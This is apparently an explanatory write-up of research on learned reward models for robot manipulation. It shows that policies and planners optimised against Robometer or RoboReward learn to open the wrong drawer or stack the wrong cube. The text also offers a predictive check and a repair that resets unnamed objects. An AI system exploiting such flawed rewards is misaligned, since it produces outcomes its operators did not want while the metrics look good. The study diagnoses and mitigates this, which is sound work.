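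They started from a policy that succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained it further with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run, and measured the results from the simulator's exact drawer positions. "True completion" in the table is a reward based on how far the middle drawer opened.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
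|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The first and last rows average five training runs each, and the other rows average three. In all five runs with Robometer's success probability, both successes and wrong-drawer failures rose, so someone who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

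Robometer's published recipe rewards progress and ends an attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability reached that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

### How a good test score hides a bad subgroup

Robometer also looked reliable before training. On the initial policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.850, meaning that a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

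Of the 424 failures in this test, 352 made no mistake about the drawer. They mostly made little progress, and Robometer could easily tell them from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-drawer failures, and against those its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

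Optimisation changes this mixture. Once a policy or a search has discarded the attempts that make no progress, it mainly has to choose between the right drawer and the wrong one, and the 0.850 is almost no evidence of Robometer's reliability in that choice.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer uses the name of the drawer by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to about 0.01. Robometer's scores evidently depended on the type of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake with the top drawer.

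### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a standard result about training that rewards a policy but penalises it for departing from its initial behaviour. If the initial policy produces an attempt τ with probability π₀(τ), and the attempt has reward r(τ), the best new policy produces it with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. With weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of all attempts, even if it scores no higher than success.

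Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial share | Average score | Weight e^(r/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
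| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, while attempts that achieve little become rarer. Using the individual scores, Luo and colleagues predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. Over eight training runs, the actual rises were 10.0 and 10.2. They treat the formula as an approximation because it can only reweight what the initial policy already does, while training also produces new behaviour.

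Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the average. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 stored noise patterns to steer it. In one run, the selector learned to choose the patterns with the highest Robometer scores more often. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

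A stacking task was a harder test of the rule. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube of nearly the same red beside it. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one. The scores of these two outcomes should therefore be compared with each other, not with the average of all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, whichever red cube was there.

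Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if the wrong cube stood in the preferred position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes swapped places, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and success reached 88%. As predicted, they also disappeared in a third arrangement that mixed in a blue cube as an alternative distractor. This is stronger evidence than the drawer calculation because the same reward model and training method produced opposite results depending on where the cubes stood.

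### Trials on a real robot

Luo and colleagues ran the drawer policies on a real arm without further training. Each row covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three training runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the repaired reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

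Robometer training nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. The difference from training on true completion is 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25). The success rates of the three trained policies are too close to rank.

### A check and a repair

The reweighting rule suggests a check that people can make before training. They run the initial policy once, label the outcomes, score the attempts with the reward model, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues used it, including seven where they made the prediction before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, and someone has to know which kind of failure to look for.

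Their repair changes the pictures that Robometer sees. After each simulated attempt:

1. The program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer will receive.
2. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and leaves the robot and the named object as they were.
3. It renders the frames again, and Robometer scores them with the original instruction.

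A robot that opened the upper drawer now appears beside an unchanged cabinet. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

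Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the gain comes from resetting the objects. Training the drawer policy with a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced its successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. In 85 of the initial 88 successes, the policy had nudged another drawer slightly.

The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can reset individual objects. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new picture shows the glass standing again, so a penalty for such damage would have to use the original frames. The repair also doesn't suit tasks where the robot must move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a lid covering the named object.

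If labels are available, a task-specific classifier can also work. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts and used it as the reward with a different starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase.

### What applies to planning

Luo and colleagues trained policies and scored real or simulated attempts, but they didn't test a planner or score predicted frames. Their rankings still matter for planning because a planner also acts on the attempts that score best. In 20,992 simulated attempts from a second starting policy and the policies trained from it, the robot opened the wrong drawer 17% of the time, but it did so in 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores. A planner choosing from the same videos by the same score would usually have opened the wrong drawer.

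MPPI, the search that averages its sampled plans, also uses a formula similar to the reweighting formula. It weights each plan by an exponential of its negative cost, so if the cost is the negative of Robometer's score, the weights are those in the table above. But MPPI then averages the actions themselves, and averaging a plan for the upper drawer with one for the middle drawer may produce a plan that opens neither.

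CEM is closer to strong optimisation, since LeWM's version keeps only the best 30 of 300 plans. If its candidates resembled the initial drawer policy's attempts, about 52 of the 300 would open the right drawer and 42 the wrong one. These plans could fill all 30 places, and Robometer's scores would barely favour the right drawer among them. A planner also has no penalty for moving away from its initial behaviour, and the only constraint is the distribution it first samples from.

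Predicted frames would add the other two sources of error, wrong predictions and unfamiliar pictures, and the study doesn't measure how these combine with the wrong-drawer problem. The check could still be used if someone executed a sample of first-round plans and scored both the predicted and the real frames. The repair would be harder to transfer. A planner that uses a simulator could reset the other objects before scoring each plan, but it would have to render every candidate again. A learned video model has no separate drawer to close, so an image editor would have to close it in the predicted frames, and editing mistakes could create new false successes.
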